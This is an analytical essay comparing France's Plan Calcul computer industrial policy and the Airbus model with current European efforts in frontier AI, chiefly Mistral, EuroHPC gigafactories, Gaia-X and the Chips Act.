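Britain formed International Computers Limited (ICL) in 1968 by merging ICT with the computer business of English Electric. The government took a minority stake and helped pay for research. ICL sold its own mainframes through the 1970s, but it needed government loan guarantees in 1981 and came to rely on the Japanese company Fujitsu for technology. Fujitsu bought most of ICL in 1990. West Germany began funding its computer industry in 1967, with Siemens among the main recipients. Siemens had a large electrical business to support it and stayed in mainframes long after Unidata, but it never came close to IBM's size.

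Japan did much better. MITI restricted imports and made IBM license its patents to Japanese companies in return for permission to manufacture there. It also supported a leasing company that bought computers from the makers and rented them to users, which spared the makers the cash problem that had ruined Bull. In the early 1970s it grouped six manufacturers into three pairs, and Fujitsu and Hitachi built machines that could run IBM's software. Fujitsu overtook IBM in the Japanese market in 1979. MITI promoted the cooperation that Allègre admires, but it also left several groups competing with one another, which France did not do in mainframes.

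The mainframe market was hard even for companies with no state plan behind them. General Electric and RCA, both far larger than CII and based in the world's biggest computer market, left it in the early 1970s, which suggests that any French champion would have struggled. But ICL and Siemens's computer business each lasted more than twenty years, while CII lasted ten, so the French plan and the politics around it probably made things worse.

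The French nuclear programme makes it hard to blame Plan Calcul's failure on French officials in general. After the 1973 oil shock, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer's government launched a programme to build a long series of similar reactors. Framatome built them, at first under licence from the American company Westinghouse, and the state electricity company, EDF, bought them. Starting from an American design did no lasting harm, and an arsenal strategy could work here because the state controlled the only customer.

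There are too few cases to separate the causes of success or failure. Japan had import controls, competing manufacturers and IBM-compatible machines at the same time, so no one can tell from its record alone which mattered most. Airbus is also a biased comparison, because people picked it as a model after it had succeeded.

### Which side frontier AI falls on

*Airbus for AI* (2025), by Tan, Jackson and colleagues, including Coyle, makes a detailed case for Airbus as a model. It proposes a "Public AI Company" in which countries such as France, Germany, Canada and Japan would train large models together, then adapt and run them at home. It notes that both industries are expensive to enter, dominated by a few companies and militarily important. Boeing's 747 programme cost $1–2 billion in the late 1960s, and the paper cites a forecast that the largest AI training runs would pass $1 billion by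 2027.

Tan and colleagues' own appendix contains much of the case against the Airbus comparison. Airlines were few and often close to governments, which could guarantee orders, whereas AI companies serve hundreds of millions of people and countless businesses. A European AI company has no captive market even at home; in mid-2025, Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the French market. Aircraft programmes lasted decades, while AI companies release new models every few months. Tan and colleagues conclude that governments will have to help mainly with computing, talent and models, and that the proposed company must work more like a research laboratory than a manufacturer.

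They would start with a few laboratories, set no permanent national quotas and plan in advance for a shutdown if the company failed to deliver. The shutdown plan addresses one of Seabright's main concerns. He found no evidence that politicians are worse than investors at picking winners, but thought politicians were much worse at ending failing projects.

Works in Progress is more sceptical, arguing that governments do best in established markets where technology changes slowly. Letters from Prometheus' *Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance* argues nearly the opposite. It says latecomers rarely catch up with the leading AI companies, so Europe should back Mistral alone and build it a five-gigawatt data centre by 2030. If AI rewards scale and commitment this strongly, it resembles aerospace more than the software industry Seabright knew in 2005. But the same argument counts against Mistral,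 which the article says is already somewhat behind the leaders.

Customers may be easier to win than they were for Unidata. Many pay for AI models by use and reach them over the internet, so changing supplier should usually take less work than rewriting mainframe software, though they can leave a European supplier just as easily. Large companies could provide steadier demand. In December 2026 eight European groups, including Mistral, BMW and Airbus, pledged to speed up AI development in Europe (Euronews, *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit*, 2026). This pledge is a much weaker commitment than Air France's order for six aircraft. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warns that Europe will get "leftovers" if it quits frontier AI (Constantin, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, 2026). His warning is a reason to want a European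 laboratory, but it does not make one more likely to succeed.

Frontier AI is therefore close to aircraft in its cost of entry but closer to computers in its customers and product cycle. The product cycle is probably the more serious obstacle. Airbus won its first American customer ten years after the governments had agreed to pay, with its first aircraft model. An AI laboratory releasing a model every quarter would produce about forty in that time, and its sponsors would have to keep funding new ones before knowing whether the earlier ones would find customers.

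## How far today's European programmes resemble Plan Calcul

Most of today's European programmes could not repeat Plan Calcul because they do not try to build a company. Gaia-X sets rules, EuroHPC buys supercomputers and shares them among researchers and firms, and the Chips Act subsidises factories owned by many companies, some of them foreign. French support for Mistral AI, which makes language models and increasingly rents out computing capacity, comes closest to Plan Calcul.

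### The choice of champion

Three French researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023 with private money. Unlike with CII, the government did not arrange a merger or pick the owners. Private investors have also supplied much of the money since. In September 2026 the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung.

Mistral AI has also raised public money. Its announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, lists the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg among the investors. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which Stanciuc (2026) describes as the European Commission's in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, co-led the round. The announcement does not give each investor's contribution, so the public share is unclear. Mistral also borrowed $830 million in March 2026 for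 a data centre near Paris, and VentureBeat names Bpifrance and La Banque Postale, also a public institution, among the seven lenders.

The French government has nevertheless come to treat Mistral as a champion. On 15 November 2026 President Macron called for a gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028, which he said would let Mistral stay in the competition or even go further (Njeh, 2026, *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul*). The order of events is better than in 1966, because Mistral had products, customers and investors before the state committed to it, whereas CII as a company had none of these when the government chose it. That does not mean a government would find Mistral any easier to drop if it fell behind.

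Mistral's ownership is also very different from CII's, with more than twenty investors in the latest round. They include the American chip maker Nvidia, which is Mistral's main supplier, and ASML, which is a customer. This spread of ownership makes a feud like the one between Thomson and CGE less likely. But Mistral has many American shareholders, and CII lost its place in Unidata because of a single American shareholder.

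### State customers

French ministries buy from Mistral, as they once did from CII. The armed forces ministry awarded Mistral a framework agreement on 16 December 2025, according to Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*. The agreement lets the forces, the ministry's departments and affiliated public bodies use Mistral's tools, under the ministry's AI agency, AMIAD. In *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, Thierry (2026) lists their uses as drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and operating a robotic unit called Pendragon.

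The civil service could become a much bigger customer. Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) describes a partnership to equip 10,000 civil servants that aims eventually to reach all 5.7 million public servants in France. Imperatrice's *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government barred its staff from using tools like ChatGPT and told them to use a French model. Numspot, a cloud company that the public Banque des Territoires founded with three private and public partners, plans to sell Mistral's tools to public bodies and regulated industries, according to LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026).

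This looks much like the 1968 letters in which the Délégation à l'informatique pressed ministries to choose CII's computers. But defence buyers are moving in a somewhat different direction. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the French arms procurement agency is rewriting its contract clauses to require open systems that can take in AI from start-ups and from AMIAD. If the agency enforces these clauses, it should be able to replace one supplier's model with another's more easily than the ministries that bought CII mainframes could change suppliers.

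Private demand is the larger difference. In early 2026 Mistral's revenue was running at over $400 million a year, up from $20 million a year earlier, and the company had more than 100 large corporate customers (The Decoder, *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*, citing a Financial Times interview). Mensch told the Davos forum that he expected revenue to exceed €1 billion in 2026 (Telecom Live, *French AI firm Mistral expects $1.2 billion in 2026 revenue*, 2026).

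Mistral does not appear to publish the share of its revenue that comes from governments, so outsiders cannot measure how much it depends on them. The share could grow quickly, on a rough calculation. If the state paid a hypothetical €5 a month for each of 5.7 million public servants, Mistral would receive about €340 million a year, or a third of the revenue Mensch expected for 2026.

Large companies are also paying for computing capacity that Mistral has yet to build. According to The Next Web's *Five of Europe's biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built*, each customer commits money for around five years, with no early exit, and gets access to the capacity when it comes online. CII never had private commitments of this kind. In July 2026 the American company Microsoft also agreed to use part of Mistral's European computing capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars,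 according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). The deal gives Mistral revenue that does not depend on French politics, but it fits awkwardly with Macron's wish to reserve part of Europe's computing capacity for European users.

In Salomon's terms, the French state is already Mistral's customer and, through public banks, one of its bankers. This falls some way short of an arsenal strategy, because the founders, not the state, act as the entrepreneur and decide what to build, and no body like the Délégation supervises the company.

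### American components

Mistral depends on American chips at least as much as CII did. Its data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, is to use 13,800 Nvidia processors and bring the installed capacity to 44 megawatts, according to heise's *European AI Autonomy*. A second site, in Sweden, will cost €1.2 billion and start with 23 megawatts, and Mistral plans to use Nvidia's next generation of chips there. Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, said of advanced AI chips in June 2026 that "there is no equivalent in Europe" (Gerut 2026, *‘Getting control where we can’*). He thought it too early for Mistral to design its own, but said the company would probably use a good European chip if someone made one.

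The difference is in what the government asked for. CII went against the terms of Plan Calcul by using American chips, but Macron publicly praised Mistral's partnership with Nvidia when the companies announced it in June 2025, as Computer Weekly reported. Mistral's computing platform will also offer GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). "Sovereign" here means that the customer controls where a model runs and who can see the data. That is a much easier goal than making everything in Europe, and CII might have looked more successful if judged by it.

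Bull is a more direct link with the 1970s. The French state nationalised CII-Honeywell-Bull in 1982, renamed it Bull and sold it in stages during the 1990s. Atos, a French IT services company, bought Bull in 2014 and later ran into serious debt. In July 2025 Atos agreed to sell its supercomputer business to the French state for up to €410 million. The business has since taken back the Bull name. The sale is due to be completed in 2026 and would return a distant successor of CII to public ownership.

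Bull serves a much narrower market than CII did. It builds very large scientific machines, which governments and research centres buy in small numbers, so it is normal for the business to depend on public customers. Bull led the construction of JUPITER, the EuroHPC supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, which uses about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Its next big machine for EuroHPC, Alice Recoque in France, will use processors from the American company AMD. A smaller part of JUPITER was meant to run on a processor from SiPearl, a French chip designer with European funding, but that chip is years behind its original schedule. SiPearl is probably the closest present-day equivalent to Sescosem, Plan Calcul's chip maker.

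### Denial of supply

In 2026 Europe had a shock comparable to the American refusal to license large computers for France's nuclear programme. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, a leading American AI company, withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) recounts the episode and argues that Washington now has, in practice, a licensing system for such models.

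Four days after the order, the French government began rolling out its sovereign AI tools to all state employees. The public accounts minister, David Amiel, discussed the Anthropic case in the interview that accompanied the launch. The government could hardly have prepared the tools in four days, so the order probably strengthened an existing policy. The refusal of the 1960s likewise added to worries that French officials already had.

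Washington aimed the earlier refusal at one country's weapons work, while the 2026 order took two models away from their users generally, for 19 days. The interruption was short, but it showed a kind of dependence that hardly existed in 1966. A company that reaches a model over the internet can lose it at once, whereas a computer already in France kept working whatever Washington decided next.

Mistral's open-weight models, which customers can download and run on their own machines, protect well against this danger but less well against a halt in chip sales. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped purchases of advanced AI chips by many countries, including Poland and Portugal but not France or Germany. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. A similar rule covering France would leave Mistral's existing data centres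 running but could stop it from building new ones. Mistral would then face much the same problem as the French atomic energy commission did.

### Scale

Most accounts put IBM's spending on System/360 at $5 billion. The French government planned to spend roughly $90 million on the first Plan Calcul, about 1.8% of that amount.

This overstates the gap, because the two sums cover different things. Thomas Watson Jr, who ran IBM, wrote in his memoirs that engineering took about $750 million. Most of the rest paid for factories, equipment and machines that earned IBM rental income. The French subsidy was 12% of the engineering cost alone. The whole French programme, including the subsidy, cost over $200 million, or at least 4% of IBM's total.

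Macron's proposal for a gigawatt of computing would cost about €50 billion over five years, or €10 billion (about $12 billion) a year. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta forecast a combined $650 billion or so of capital spending for the year, most of it for data centres and their equipment. The proposal's annual cost is again about 1.8% of the American companies' spending.

| | European sum | American sum | Ratio |
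|---|---|---|---|
| Plan Calcul subsidy against all System/360 spending | $90 million | $5 billion | 1 to 55 |
| Plan Calcul subsidy against System/360 engineering | $90 million | $750 million | 1 to 8 |
| Macron's proposal against four US companies, per year | $12 billion | $650 billion | 1 to 54 |
| Macron's proposal against the Stargate plan, per year | $12 billion | $125 billion | 1 to 10 |

The match between the first and third rows is a coincidence. The four American companies build data centres around the world, including in Europe, and much of the capacity serves ordinary cloud customers. But the total omits other large American builders, such as Oracle and xAI. A single project, Stargate, may be a fairer comparison. OpenAI and its partners announced its data centres in January 2025 with a target of $500 billion over four years. Per year, Macron's sum is about a tenth as large. Both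 sums are targets, not money already spent.

Plan Calcul's $90 million was state subsidy, while the €50 billion would have to come from both public and private sources. Macron mentioned a public-private fund for large investments and a possible technology sovereignty fund but gave no amounts for either, and he still has to win support for the strategy in the EU budget. The state could therefore pay a much smaller share of the total than it did in the 1960s.

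Macron's figure of €50 billion is plausible for a gigawatt. In February 2025 the French presidency put the cost of a campus of up to one gigawatt at €30–50 billion, as Fortune (2025) reported. The date looks harder to meet. Mistral plans 200 megawatts across Europe by 2027, according to Nvidia, and up to one gigawatt by 2030. Macron wants the gigawatt two years earlier, and the capacity at Bruyères-le-Châtel is less than a twentieth of a gigawatt.

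### Joint action

Gaia-X asked much less of its members than Unidata did. The French and German economy ministries began it in 2019 so that customers could combine and compare cloud services under common rules. It has produced technical specifications, labels for services that meet its standards, and "clearing houses" that check compliance automatically. Catena-X, a data network for the car industry, builds on its principles. Gaia-X has not produced a European rival to Amazon's cloud, although some politicians talked as if it would.

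Gaia-X's members disagreed over whether to admit large foreign providers, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba. Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, announced in November 2021 that it would leave, complaining that the project now favoured the status quo. Siemens and Philips had similarly objected to Honeywell's involvement in 1975. Scaleway's departure had much smaller consequences than CII's, because the other members could keep using the same standards, whereas Unidata lost its two largest computers when CII left.

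The Chips Act, in force since 2023, resembles Plan Calcul more in its ambition than in its method. It aims to raise the EU's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. In *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), the European Court of Auditors judged this very unlikely. The Commission itself forecast that the share would rise only from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030. The auditors also found that the Commission controlled €4.5 billion of the estimated €86 billion in funding, with the rest due from member states and industry. By comparison, the world's leading chip makers had budgeted €405 billion of investment between 2020 and 2023.

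Much of the money was meant for foreign companies. Germany promised about €10 billion for an Intel plant in Magdeburg, which Intel cancelled in July 2025. Germany is also subsidising a plant in Dresden in which the Taiwanese company TSMC holds a majority stake alongside three European chip makers. De Gaulle's planners would not have accepted a foreign majority owner, but TSMC brings manufacturing experience that Sescosem lacked. In September 2025 all 27 member states signed a Dutch-led declaration on a successor to the Chips Act, usually called Chips Act 2.0. The declaration put more weight on resilience and on making Europe indispensable to other countries' chip supply. Those goals are more realistic than the target of a fifth of the world market, but will be harder for auditors to check.

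EuroHPC is the clearest case of sharing computing without building a champion company. It has selected 19 sites for funding as AI factories, which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers and technical help. Some could start on machines EuroHPC already had, such as those in Finland, Italy and Spain, while others depend on new ones.

The gigafactories are later and much larger, and none is running. The Commission announced the idea in February 2025 and received 76 expressions of interest that June, but opened formal bidding only on 30 July 2026. It wants up to seven sites with at least 100,000 advanced chips each (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The plan assumes €10 billion of public money and €20 billion from private investors, of which only about €1 billion was committed at the time. The Commission hopes to have the sites running by mid-2028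 (Andrei Stan, 2026, *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*, on the Romanian news site HotNews).

The budget for each site is tight. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the Commission's estimate as at least €4–5 billion per site. Mistral borrowed $830 million to install 13,800 Nvidia processors, or about $60,000 each. At that price, 100,000 processors would cost $6 billion, or around €5 billion, and the real figure could be higher because the loan may not cover all of Mistral's costs.

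Open Future also points out that public money can act as guaranteed demand for the gigafactories. France used public money in the same way to support CII-Honeywell-Bull. The risk of dependence on the state is smaller if several operators compete and can rent their capacity to anyone, since a site that loses one AI company as a customer can look for another. But a gigafactory with few private users would rely on the state much as CII did.

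EFAI, the new European research laboratory, is harder to classify. It goes further than Gaia-X or EuroHPC because its founding governments want it to do research itself. Siemens, one of the Unidata partners, attended the Paris summit on the day the governments announced EFAI, along with Mistral, Airbus and five other companies, according to the Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026). So did ASML, which began in 1984 as a joint venture of Philips. As long as EFAI only does research, its members do not have to divide up products or sales territories. If its models become good enough to sell, the members will need to agree on who sells them, and Mistral would then have a publicly supported competitor.
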